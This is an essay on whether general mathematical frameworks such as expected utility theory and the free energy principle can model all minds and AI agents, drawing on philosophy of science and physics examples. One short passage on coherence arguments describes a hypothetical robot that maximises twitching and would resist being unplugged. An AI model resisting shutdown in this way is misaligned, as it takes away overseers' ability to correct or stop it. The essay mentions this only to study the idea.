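# Can a General Formalism Model Minds and AI Agents?

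## What it means for a formal framework to be general

A general formalism of mind would be a single mathematical framework that covers every system that thinks or acts, including people, animals, firms and computer programs. Several frameworks have roughly this aim. Expected utility theory, from economics and statistics, treats an agent as choosing the action whose outcomes it values most on average. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats anything that holds itself together, from a cell to a brain, as if it were drawing statistical conclusions about its surroundings. Universal intelligence scores an agent by how well it does across every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI is the ideal agent that would get the top score, though no real computer could run it. Unified theories of cognition mainly concern humans, and are meant to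 explain memory, learning and problem solving with one fixed set of mechanisms.

AI researchers have a practical reason to care whether a framework is general, because much of the argument about advanced AI concerns machines that nobody has built and so nobody can test. A framework that covered every agent would cover those machines before they existed. What researchers could learn from it depends on what "cover" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims. Some of these can be settled by mathematical proof, but others require experiments.

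### One equation, a spring and a circuit

Hang a weight on a spring, pull it down and let go. Write $x$ for the distance of the weight from its resting place, $m$ for its mass, $k$ for the stiffness of the spring, $\gamma m$ for the strength of the friction and $F$ for any outside push. The motion obeys

$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}+\gamma m\frac{dx}{dt}+kx=F.$$

Now connect a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in a loop. Write $q$ for the charge on the capacitor, $L$ for the inductance of the coil (its opposition to any change in the current), $R$ for the resistance, $C$ for the capacitance and $V$ for the voltage across the whole loop:

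$$L\frac{d^2q}{dt^2}+R\frac{dq}{dt}+\frac{q}{C}=V.$$

This is the same equation with different symbols. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Linear Systems and Review* matches mass with inductance, stiffness with one over capacitance, and displacement with charge. To learn how badly a car will shake on a bumpy road, engineers can therefore build a circuit with coils for the inertia of the wheels, capacitors for the springs and resistors for the shock absorbers. They feed in a voltage that imitates the bumps and read the left wheel's motion off a capacitor. They can then test a different shock absorber by turning a dial to change the resistance.

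The pattern that both lines share, together with the rules for solving it, is a formalism, which is a mathematical language whose symbols do not yet stand for anything. An interpretation specifies which real things the symbols stand for and how closely they must match. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses the term "formal analogy" for two systems that interpret the same formal calculus in this way.) A model of one system also needs that system's details. If the weight is 2 kilograms, the spring pulls back with 50 newtons for every metre of stretch, and the friction is too small to matter, the equation gives one full swing every 1.26 seconds. An empirical theory is a broader claim about how a class of things behaves, such as the claim that springs pull back in proportion to their stretch, and observation can contradict it.

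Springs do this only up to a point. A spring breaks if pulled hard enough. If the weight rubs along an ordinary table, where friction does not grow with speed, the equation needs a different term. The theory is then wrong about that spring or that table, but the mathematics and the circuit are unchanged.

In *Who is a Modeler?*, the philosopher of science Michael Weisberg (2004) calls a model's interpretation its "construal" and divides it into four parts. The assignment links each part of the model to a part of the target. These links can be far from obvious, as when chemists use the equation for a spring to model the bond between two atoms. The intended scope specifies which features of the target the modeller wants to represent. The other two parts are standards of accuracy. One sets how close the model's output must come to the real values, and the other sets how closely the model's structure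 must match the causes at work in the target. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an equation is a good model, because they hold it to different standards.

Philosophers still disagree about whether models work by representing a target. Artefactualists stress that models are made objects, while Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, defends the older view that a model represents its target through an interpretation. Either way, anyone who makes a claim about all agents has to say what the symbols refer to.

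### The same mathematics for chemicals and for sharks

Mel Andrews, another philosopher of science, has applied this distinction to a framework for minds. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, begins with a case from ecology. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote down equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations that Andrews treats as formally equivalent for the fish of the Adriatic. With $V$ now the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, they run

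$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baVP-mP,$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate at which predators catch prey and $b$ the rate at which they turn the catch into young.

Setting both equations to zero gives average populations of $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey, a ratio of $rb/m$. Heavy fishing lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls in favour of the prey, while a pause in fishing favours predators such as sharks. Volterra had set out to explain a pattern that his son-in-law, the biologist Umberto D'Ancona, had seen in fish-market statistics. Predators multiplied during the First World War, when fishing had dropped off, while squid and cod declined. Weisberg recounts that Egon Pearson was unconvinced and argued that D'Ancona had ignored changes in fishing techniques. This is a good objection to the claim about fish,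 but it doesn't apply to the equations themselves or to Lotka's chemistry.

Andrews treats the free energy principle as bare equations. Researchers have used it to build models of the cortex, embryonic development and social behaviour. Some of these models assume that organisms carry internal representations of the world, and others do not. If the principle were a theory, it would be committed to all of these models at once. Andrews therefore uses the name only for the mathematics, accepts that the mathematics has no empirical content, and does not consider this a fault. Each model then needs its own evidence. On this view, no experiment can refute the principle, but one model's success does not support the principle or any other model.

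### Describing every orbit and predicting one

Generality itself comes in two kinds, and the astronomy of epicycles shows the gap between them. Greek astronomers described the path of a planet as circle upon circle: a large one, a smaller one (the epicycle) whose centre travels round the large one, perhaps a third whose centre travels round the second. In the notation of complex numbers, the position at time $t$ is

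$$R_0e^{i\omega_0t}+R_1e^{i\omega_1t}+R_2e^{i\omega_2t}+\dots$$

where each $R$ is the radius of a circle and each $\omega$ the speed of rotation on it. As *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) explains, this is in effect a Fourier series, a sum of simple oscillations, and enough circles will approximate any reasonable periodic motion. The range is wide. *Simpsons Mathematics*, a page on the website of the science writer Simon Singh, points out that a planet on suitable epicycles could trace the outline of Homer Simpson.

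Expressive generality is the ability of a formalism to represent every system in a class. Epicycles, the circles moving on circles that astronomers used to describe planetary motion, have this generality by a theorem, so no observation could refute it, but it also doesn't help astronomers decide what to observe. Epicycles could represent a planet on a square path as well as they represent Mars. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* notes that in an Earth-centred system, an astronomer could scale each planet's circles up or down separately and still match the observations, so the distances of the planets remained an open problem.

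Newton's law of gravitation has predictive generality because it excludes some behaviour for every system it covers. If the Sun's pull falls off with the square of the distance, and other pulls are negligible, a planet must move on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so a square path is impossible. A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth must also take eight years to go round. *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law via linear perturbation theory* (2008) derives epicycles from the force, writing an orbit as an infinite sum of them.

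The Greeks' approach was still reasonable, because once an astronomer fixes the number, sizes and speeds of the circles, the result is a particular model that predicts positions for every night and can be wrong. According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), fairly simple extensions of the early modern circle models, some with only an extra epicycle or two, could have matched Tycho Brahe's observations, which Kepler used. Newton's mechanics also has a purely expressive component, the second law (force equals mass times acceleration), which fits any smooth path if one may define the force afterwards as whatever produces the acceleration. The law rules out paths only once someone specifies the force. So when someone says that a framework accounts for all behaviour, we can ask what plays the role of the force law, and whether anyone specified it before looking at the behaviour.

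A theory can rule out outcomes across a wide class of systems without giving precise numbers. Weisberg describes how the ecologist Joan Roughgarden examined several predator-prey models, including one in which crowding slows the growth of the prey and one in which predators get full. In each, a poison that kills both species raises the share of prey. Farmers can take this as a general warning about such poisons, but they can't use it to forecast the populations on a particular farm. A health department trying to rid a city of rats would want precise figures for that city, whether or not they held anywhere else.

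### Agents, environments and a lawn

In most of these frameworks, an agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions. Its environment is whatever the observations come from and the actions affect. For example, an automatic lawn sprinkler might check each morning whether a barometer is falling or steady, then either water the lawn or leave the valve shut. The history is the record of readings and actions so far. A policy, such as "water unless the barometer is falling", is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each possible history.

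A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from, before any evidence comes in. Let the prior probability of rain be 40 per cent. Utilities are numbers for how good each outcome is, and here the owner of the lawn might settle on these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 8 |
| Leave shut | 10 | 0 |

Expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by probability. Under the prior alone, the expected utility is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 for watering and 4 for leaving the valve shut. Now suppose the barometer falls on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. After a falling reading, the probability of rain is 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent, and leaving the valve shut is better (7.3 against 6.5). After a steady reading, the probability of rain is 14 per cent, and watering is better (7.7 against 1.4). The policy with the highest expected utility is therefore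 to water unless the barometer is falling.

### Four meanings of "models all agents"

Suppose someone announces that expected utility theory models all agents, this sprinkler included.

A claim that a theory is general may mean only that the theory *can describe* every agent, in the sense that for each agent some prior and some set of utilities make its policy the best one. The evidence for this is a proof, not observations of sprinklers. Andrews cites a result of this kind, the complete class theorem, by which any decision procedure that works from a measure of loss is, under certain assumptions, the best one for some prior. The usual assumption is that no rival procedure does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The description need not be unique. With the utilities in the table, every prior between one third and eight ninths gives the same policy, so years of watching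 the valve would not show which prior is right. There may be no right one, since a sealed metal capsule that swells when the air pressure drops and pushes the valve shut would produce the same behaviour without using probabilities.

A bolder claim is that every agent *behaves as the theory predicts*. Testing this requires fixing the prior and the utilities first, then changing the circumstances. Suppose the price of water rises enough to lower the utility of watering by 7 points. The valve should now stay shut even on steady mornings, because watering has an expected utility of 0.7 and staying shut has 1.4. A controller that computes expected utility from the current price would keep the valve shut. The metal capsule would go on watering, and one such failure refutes a claim about all agents. A defender can reply that money evidently has no place in this sprinkler's utilities, and adjust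 them to fit. But this defends only the claim that the theory can describe the sprinkler, which nobody had disputed.

Calling a framework general may also mean that every agent *has the theory's parts inside it*. To test this, an investigator has to look inside the controller, find a component that represents the probability of rain, check that it changes with the barometer, and alter it to see whether the valve responds. Observing behaviour is not enough, because the capsule and the computing controller act alike as long as the price of water stays the same. The right parts also don't guarantee the right behaviour, since a controller can calculate the probability of rain well and still flood the lawn because the valve sticks. The claims about behaviour and parts correspond to Weisberg's two standards of accuracy, one for outputs and one for internal workings, and a system can meet either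 without the other.

Finally, the claim may be that every agent *ought to follow* the theory. A gardener who waters at random is not a counterexample to this claim, but the claim needs an argument, either from principles of rational preference or from what people lose by not following the theory. Here, watering every day gives an average utility of 7.2 and following the barometer gives 7.52, so ignoring the barometer loses 0.32 on average. The argument applies only to someone whose aims the utilities accurately represent. It also assumes that working out the best policy takes no time or effort, which is an idealisation (a deliberate falsehood that keeps a model tractable). This assumption is fairly harmless for a lawn, but it may not be for an agent that has to plan across millions of possible histories.

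It is a mistake to treat a proof that a framework can describe every agent as proof of what agents do or contain. Andrews finds this mistake in the literature on the free energy principle. When a modeller represents an organism with the principle's tools, the organism in the model will behave according to the mathematics, but we can't infer anything about living things from that.

The temptation is greater with future AI systems, since nobody can yet test their behaviour or examine their internals. Reasoning about things that do not exist is legitimate. Weisberg mentions the biologist R. A. Fisher, who held that the way to understand why sexual reproduction always involves two sexes was to model a species with three. Such a model shows what would follow if certain conditions held. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, a post by a researcher seeking a mathematical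 theory of agents, similarly says that a theorem's conclusion holds to the extent that its abstraction fits the situation, and that AI systems will probably fit different abstractions in different contexts.

A theorem's conditions define its domain, the set of systems for which it has been proved. Applying the theorem to a future machine requires a separate argument that the machine will meet those conditions. That argument needs evidence from outside the formalism, such as how engineers train such systems or how existing ones behave. A limited domain is not in itself a defect; Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light, but engineers still use it to design bridges because they know that bridges move far more slowly.

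## When a limited domain is harmless and when it is not

Physicists can calculate how large Newton's error is at any given speed. Take kinetic energy, the energy that an object has because it is moving. For an object of mass $m$ and speed $v$, Newtonian mechanics gives $\tfrac12 mv^2$. Special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, gives

$$E=(\gamma-1)mc^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

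where $c$ is the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres a second. The two formulas look unrelated, but expanding $\gamma$ as a series in $v^2/c^2$ turns the relativistic one into

$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2\left(1+\frac34\frac{v^2}{c^2}+\frac58\frac{v^4}{c^4}+\dots\right).$$

Newton's formula is the first term, and the remaining terms add up to its error. For slow objects, nearly all of that error comes from the term $\tfrac34 v^2/c^2$.

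The Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is too low by about three quarters of the square of that fraction, or 7.5 parts in a billion. Each kilogram of the Earth has about 450 million joules of kinetic energy from this motion, and Newton's formula gives a figure 3.4 joules too low, which is the energy the kilogram would gain by falling 34 centimetres. At half the speed of light, $\gamma$ is $1/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 1.155. The kinetic energy is then $0.155\,mc^2$, while Newton's formula gives $0.125\,mc^2$, which is 19 per cent too low.

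So the later theory predicts the earlier theory's errors and explains why nobody noticed them for so long. It also lets us define a regime, a range of conditions in which an approximation stays within a stated error. Newton's formula is accurate to within 1 per cent at speeds up to about 34,600 kilometres a second, and to within one part in a million up to about 346 kilometres a second.

Speed is only one of the conditions. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) adds that energies must be large enough to ignore quantum effects, and distances small enough to ignore the curvature of space. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. The electron in a hydrogen atom typically moves at less than 1 per cent of the speed of light, so relativity changes its kinetic energy by only a few thousandths of a per cent. Yet classical physics cannot explain why the atom doesn't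 collapse.

### Steam just above boiling point

The ideal gas law is the other standard example of a useful theory with limits. It relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas:

$$PV=nRT,$$

where $R$ is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. This is false of every gas, but it hardly matters when the molecules are far apart. For steam at 300 degrees Celsius and ordinary atmospheric pressure, the law overstates the volume by about 0.2 per cent. At 100 degrees, just before the steam condenses, the law gives 1.70 cubic metres for each kilogram and the true figure is 1.67, an error of 1.6 per cent.

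If the steam cools by one more degree at the same pressure, it turns into roughly a litre of water. The law predicts that it will shrink by only about 0.3 per cent, so the predicted volume is too large by a factor of more than 1,600.

Here too a later theory explains the failure. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals put the missing features back:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT,$$

with $a$ for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the room that they take up. When the gas is thin, both corrections become negligible and the ideal gas law returns. When the molecules are cold and crowded, their attraction can pull them together into a liquid.

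The two cases differ in how the error grows. The error in Newton's laws rises smoothly with speed, so misjudging a spacecraft's speed by a few per cent is harmless. The gas law's error stays small and then jumps. An engineer who measured it at 300, 200 and 100 degrees would find only small errors and no sign of the jump at 99.

### Two centuries without a known boundary

For two centuries after Newton published his theory in 1687, nobody could have done this calculation for it. Physicists and astronomers used the theory without knowing where it stopped working. Some of its best results came when it seemed to be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the deviation. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that spot.

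Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. Its perihelion, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun, moves round slowly, and the pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that a small part remained unexplained, now measured at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun, but astronomers found no planet there. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, gave the right figure without an extra planet. The discrepancy between the older prediction and the observed orbit is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, but astronomers could detect it because it adds up over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury makes each century.

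A navigator in 1850 lost nothing by not knowing where Newtonian mechanics fails, because ships, tides and the Moon were well inside the range that others had already tested. But if a physicist that year had calculated the kinetic energy of something moving at half the speed of light, about 3,000 times as fast as Mercury, the answer would have been 19 per cent too low, and nothing in the theory would have revealed the error. Not knowing a theory's limits is therefore a good reason to distrust it far outside the range where it has been working, but not to stop using it within that range. Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. The orbits of Uranus and Mercury both disagreed with the calculations, but astronomers had missed a planet, Neptune, in the first case, and the theory was wrong in the second.

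### Theories that state their own limits

Physicists now have theories that do better than Newton's on this point. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* describes an effective theory as one that captures what is physically relevant in a given domain. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that effective field theories, which describe particles and forces up to some limiting energy, come with a specification of where they apply. Unknown physics above the limit can affect events below it only through corrections that shrink as their energy falls further below the limit.

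Suppose a theory's limit is $10^{11}$ electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt) and someone applies it to events at $10^9$. The ratio is one to a hundred, so a correction that depends on its square would be about one part in ten thousand. Carroll concludes that the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, will remain accurate for everyday matters whatever physicists discover at higher energies. Newtonian gravity contained no such limit, so nobody could have found its boundary by studying the theory. Carroll's argument holds only if the quantum field framework is right.

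This is probably the best a theory can offer, but few theories offer it. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) points out that physicists commonly treat their best descriptions as effective whether or not they have an effective field theory to support this. Physicists who know the full theory can derive a low-energy version that captures everything relevant below a chosen energy, but those who work upwards from low energies are talking about a regime of a theory that nobody has specified. Anyone who says that a framework for minds holds "in the regime of ordinary agents" is in the same position, and needs to name a quantity that plays the role of $v/c$ and estimate how the error grows with it.

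### Laws that need shielding

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks laws have another kind of boundary. In *The Dappled World*, Cartwright (1999) argues that the world is a patchwork in which some things are precisely ordered, some are roughly regular and others behave in their own ways, rather than a world ordered by a single elegant theory. In her *Introduction* to a symposium on the book, she says that even with our most successful theories, we are entitled to claim only that a law holds so long as nothing happens that the theory cannot represent. Philosophers call this condition a *ceteris paribus* clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

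Experimenters work hard to satisfy the clause. They exclude every influence they don't know how to model, and only then require the law's prediction to come true. Engineers do much the same when they build a microchip. Cartwright calls the result a "nomological machine", a fixed arrangement of parts with known capacities that behaves regularly as long as nothing interferes. A battery is one example, and the planetary system is another, though its shielding is natural.

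Cartwright suspects that some events outside such machines follow no law. Her critic Peter Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, discusses a thousand-dollar bill fluttering in St. Stephen's Square. Gravity pulls on the bill, but nobody has a model that predicts where it will land. Lipton accepts that scientists have tried and failed to model many such things, but he has no idea whether they would have succeeded more often if laws did govern everything, because the laws might be too complex for us to apply. The failures are therefore weak evidence for a patchwork world, and he thinks the successes are equally weak evidence for universal law. He also notes that shielding is always a matter of degree. No laboratory gets rid of all dust, friction and noise, so if interference could abolish laws, no laws would hold in laboratories either.

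Lipton's objection is strong against the claim about what the world is like, but it leaves the practical advice intact, as he more or less grants. Someone who believes in universal law is no better at predicting where the bill will land. Neither of them addresses the fact that shielding doesn't help a theory outside its regime. A single proton moving through an empty tube at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 145 million electronvolts, but Newton's formula gives 117 million, even though nothing interfered with the proton. A user of a theory has to check both for outside influences and that the system is in the right range, and passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the other.

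### What survives a change

Another philosopher, James Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, drops the requirement that an explanation include a law. He asks instead whether a generalisation is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. The most important changes are interventions, in which someone alters one quantity from outside to see what happens to another. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so the link fails under intervention. The gas law holds when someone heats a sealed flask of steam from 150 to 300°C, because the pressure rises by about 35 per cent, as the law predicts.

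For Woodward, a generalisation can be invariant within a domain and still have exceptions outside it, and invariance comes in degrees. This seems right about steam. The gas law explains the pressure in the hot flask even though steam condenses when it is cold. As Imbert (2013) describes the account, the larger the domain in which a generalisation is invariant, the deeper the explanation. (Imbert objects to Woodward's treatment of relevance.) By that measure, relativity explains a planet's motion more deeply than Newton's theory does, but Newton's theory still explains it.

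Woodward's account is less useful for finding where a law stops holding. To learn that the law fails for steam at 99 degrees, somebody has to cool the steam or have a second theory that predicts the failure. Nobody in 1850 could have tested the laws of motion by accelerating something to half the speed of light. A law's invariance under the changes people have made is good evidence that it will hold under similar changes, but much weaker evidence that it will hold under very different ones.

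### The price of generality

The biologist Richard Levins thought scientists often have to choose a limited domain, whereas the accounts so far treat it as something they discover. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he imagines a complete model of an ecological community. It might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each. Even if a computer could solve the equations, nobody would understand the answer. Levins says no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as biologists would like, and he describes three ways of giving something up.

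Fishery biologists tend to give up generality to get accurate short-term forecasts for one population. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They write general equations, such as Volterra's for predators and prey, which leave out time lags and crowding, and hope that "small deviations from realism result in small deviations in the conclusions", as with a perfect gas. This hope sometimes fails even for gases, as the steam shows. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of an effect.

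One of his examples compares a specialist, which multiplies by 1.8 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones, with a generalist, which multiplies by 1.1 in both. If every animal encounters an even mixture of wet and dry places, growth depends on the average of the two multipliers, and the specialist does better, with 1.2 against 1.1. If wet and dry years alternate, growth depends on their product. Over two years the specialist grows by 8 per cent (1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08) and the generalist by 21 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), so uncertainty about the future favours the generalist.

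Levins reached the same general conclusion from three models. One compares two habitats, another lets conditions vary continuously and gives the species a fixed amount of tolerance to spread over them, and the third follows a single gene with two variants. He added the genetic model because the other two ignored genetics, so their agreement might have come from a shared mistake. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that holds across such different models a robust theorem.

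He also gives a fragile theorem. A standard equation for population growth is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{rx(K-x)}{K},$$

where $x$ is the size of the population, $r$ its growth rate and $K$ the number that the environment can support. From this equation, Levins says, one can derive that faster-growing species have smaller populations on average. Now subtract a term $px$ for predators that eat a fixed share of the population. The population then settles at $K(1-p/r)$. With $K=1000$ and $p=0.1$, a species with $r=0.2$ settles at 500 and one with $r=0.5$ at 800, so the faster-growing species has the larger population. Levins concludes that nobody can assert the theorem as a biological fact.

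Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober challenged the trade-off in 1993, arguing that generality, realism and precision sometimes cannot vary independently. They counted a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it includes more of the variables known to matter. By these definitions, adding a variable can improve a model in several respects at once. Odenbaugh (2002) discusses their objection in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, which revisits Levins. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) asks "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" if extra terms always helped. He agrees that a bad model can improve in every respect, but says the trade-off applies only to models that are already about as good as current methods allow.

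This is a fair reply, but it makes the trade-off harder to test, since nobody can be certain that a model is as good as current methods allow. Weisberg, in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), defends Levins and reads him as mainly justifying the use of several idealised models together. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, thinks the whole debate has given too little attention to practical trade-offs. Whoever is right about the details, a framework that covers every possible agent has probably sacrificed something for that generality, and it is worth finding out what.

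### Four questions about a limited domain

The four questions below are this report's synthesis of these writers' arguments, not an established test. None of the writers offers a checklist.

One test of a limited domain is whether we can tell that its conditions hold without first checking whether the theory succeeds. Newton's theory passes, because anyone can measure a speed without calculating a kinetic energy. *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright, 2014) describes the long-standing difficulty of giving a *ceteris paribus* clause a meaning without emptying the law of content. A borderline case from Levins is the equation $dN/dt=rN$, which describes a population growing forever at a steady rate. It fails as a general description, but bacteriologists apply it only to the "logarithmic phase" of growth, where, he says, it applies by definition. The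 statement that bacteria obey the equation in that phase therefore can't be wrong. Bacteriologists still learn something from the equation, because $r$ differs between species and helps to tell them apart.

A limited domain is harmful when the only way to tell whether a case falls inside it is to see whether the claim held. Consider a hypothetical fund manager who sells a formula that predicts share prices "in a normal market". When the formula fails in March, he says that March was not normal, but his only evidence is that the formula failed. He could fix this by defining a normal market in advance, perhaps as one in which no share moved by more than 5 per cent in the previous week. His customers could then find out whether the formula is wrong.

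Clear conditions help only if the target meets them or comes close with a known error. The Earth isn't standing still, so it doesn't strictly meet the condition for Newton's formula, but we know the error is 7.5 parts in a billion. Now suppose a planner has to decide whether one gate is enough for a sports ground. On average, 9 people arrive a minute and the gate can let through 10. A textbook formula for queues gives an average wait of 54 seconds, assuming that people arrive independently at random and that the time each takes at the gate also varies at random in a particular way. But these spectators come by train, 800 at a time, every 89 minutes. Each trainload takes 80 minutes to get through, so the average wait is about 40 minutes. The formula is a correct theorem with clear conditions, but the planner applied it to a crowd that doesn't meet them and had no estimate of the error.

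Real systems seldom meet a theorem's conditions exactly, so its usefulness often depends on whether its conclusion survives small violations of them. Suppose that two identical delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. Each robot steps forward, sees the other coming, steps back, waits exactly two seconds and tries again. The company that owns them proves that they will do this forever and concludes that it needs wider corridors. But if one robot's clock runs 0.1% fast, the gap between their moves grows with each attempt, until one robot sees the other coming before it has moved, and waits. The proof requires the clocks to run at exactly the same rate, which no two real clocks do. The company would have discovered this problem if it had used Levins's method and tried several models with slightly different robots.

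Small violations can also cause errors that build up slowly, so we need to know what the conclusion is about. For example, Newton's theory was accurate enough to predict where Mercury would be a month later, but not which way its orbit would point after a century.

Finally, *what does the theory still rule out inside its domain?* The gas law rules out a fall in pressure when a sealed flask of hot steam is heated. Now suppose a dog trainer holds that a dog, while awake, always acts on its strongest current drive. We can easily tell when a dog is awake, the dog in front of us is awake, and slight drowsiness makes no difference. But the trainer identifies the strongest drive by watching what the dog does. If it eats, hunger was strongest, and if it leaves the food to bark at the door, the drive to guard was. No behavior could contradict her theory. If she instead measured hunger by the hours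 since the last meal, and said that after twelve hours it beats every other drive, then one dog that hadn't eaten for twelve hours and left a full bowl to bark at the door would refute the theory. Several of the frameworks for minds and agents have the same problem as her first version, on a much larger scale.

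## Frameworks that can describe any system

The dog trainer could always name the strongest drive because she worked it out from whatever the dog had just done. Expected utility theory lets us work out a utility function from behavior in the same way for any agent whose policy is deterministic, meaning that it gives exactly one action after each history.

Take any such policy and call it $\pi$. Write a complete history as $h=a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the observation that follows it. Then define the utility of a history like this:

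$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take at that point,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets a utility of 1, whatever its environment does. A policy that has some chance of departing from $\pi$ gets less than 1 on average. So $\pi$ has the highest expected utility, and the proof uses no facts about $\pi$.

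There is an even cheaper construction, which gives every history a utility of 0. Every policy then ties for best.

### A robot that only twitches

In an argument about advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons that highly optimised agents will look to us like maximisers of expected utility, because agents that choose inconsistently throw away things they value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the first construction to reply that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. Others had noticed this before him, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* acknowledges. The next section discusses whether Yudkowsky's argument has premises that answer this objection.

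His example is a robot that twitches its arm once a second for ten seconds and ignores everything around it. Each second it could have either twitched or kept still, so there are 1,024 possible sequences of actions. If the utility function gives 1 to the sequence that happened and 0 to the other 1,023, the robot is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. If its motor burns out after the sixth twitch, we can instead give 1 to the sequence of six twitches followed by four seconds of stillness, and the robot is still a perfect maximiser.

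Shah distinguishes this robot from one that tries to cause as much twitching as possible. The second robot would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and Shah agrees that it could be dangerous. Both robots maximise expected utility, so knowing that a machine does this isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

The proof works only if the utility is all or nothing. Suppose each correct action earns one point, and the robot's policy is to twitch for nine seconds, press its own off switch on the tenth, and go back to twitching if it is still on. Following the policy earns 10 points. A robot that skipped the switch would miss one point but earn another every second after that, so its total would eventually pass 10 and the policy would no longer be the best one.

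The all-or-nothing function restates the policy in different notation. Nobody can use it to predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing what the policy does after every history.

A narrower kind of utility function might not fit every system. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers someone who pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 to go on to Berkeley, and 50 to return to San Francisco. This traveller has wasted 150 dollars if utilities attach to the state of the world at a single moment, but may have wanted to make the round trip if utilities attach to whole histories.

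Behaviour can therefore count against a theory that allows only utilities over momentary states, but Ngo finds two faults with this restriction. It rules out some reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, and the state of the world in any one year may not contain enough information to settle whether she has succeeded. The restriction is also easy to evade, because the traveller never gets back to quite the same state. He is older and perhaps sunburnt, and a determined defender can say that he prefers San Francisco with a sunburn. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. At that point Ngo would give up on formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and use a notion of "goal-directedness" that is openly subjective. (He later added a note that he is no longer confident in the details, though he stands by the general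 argument.)

That may be giving up too early, because even a subjective choice of utilities can be tested if someone makes it in advance, as with the sprinkler. For example, a thermostat is set to turn a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The claim that its utility depends only on how close the room is to 20 degrees would fail if the thermostat kept heating a room that had reached 25.

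### Putnam's rock

Philosophers of mind have the same problem with computation. Many of them hold that having a mind means running the right program, whatever the hardware. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published a proof implying that an ordinary rock runs every program of a certain kind, which would undermine this view. David Chalmers sets out the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

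A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In the simplest kind, nothing from outside affects the sequence. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, and he asks whether a rock does the same between 12:00 and 12:07. He assumes that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity reaching it keep changing. The states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_1$, therefore don't overlap with those of the second minute, $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$. If $a$ means "in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ means "in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", then the rock goes through $abababa$ over the seven minutes, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA.

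This method can describe a rock as running any automaton without inputs. We run the automaton on paper, note its state at each step, and label successive minutes of the rock's existence with those states. John Searle argues similarly, but in less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. He concludes that computation exists only relative to an observer.

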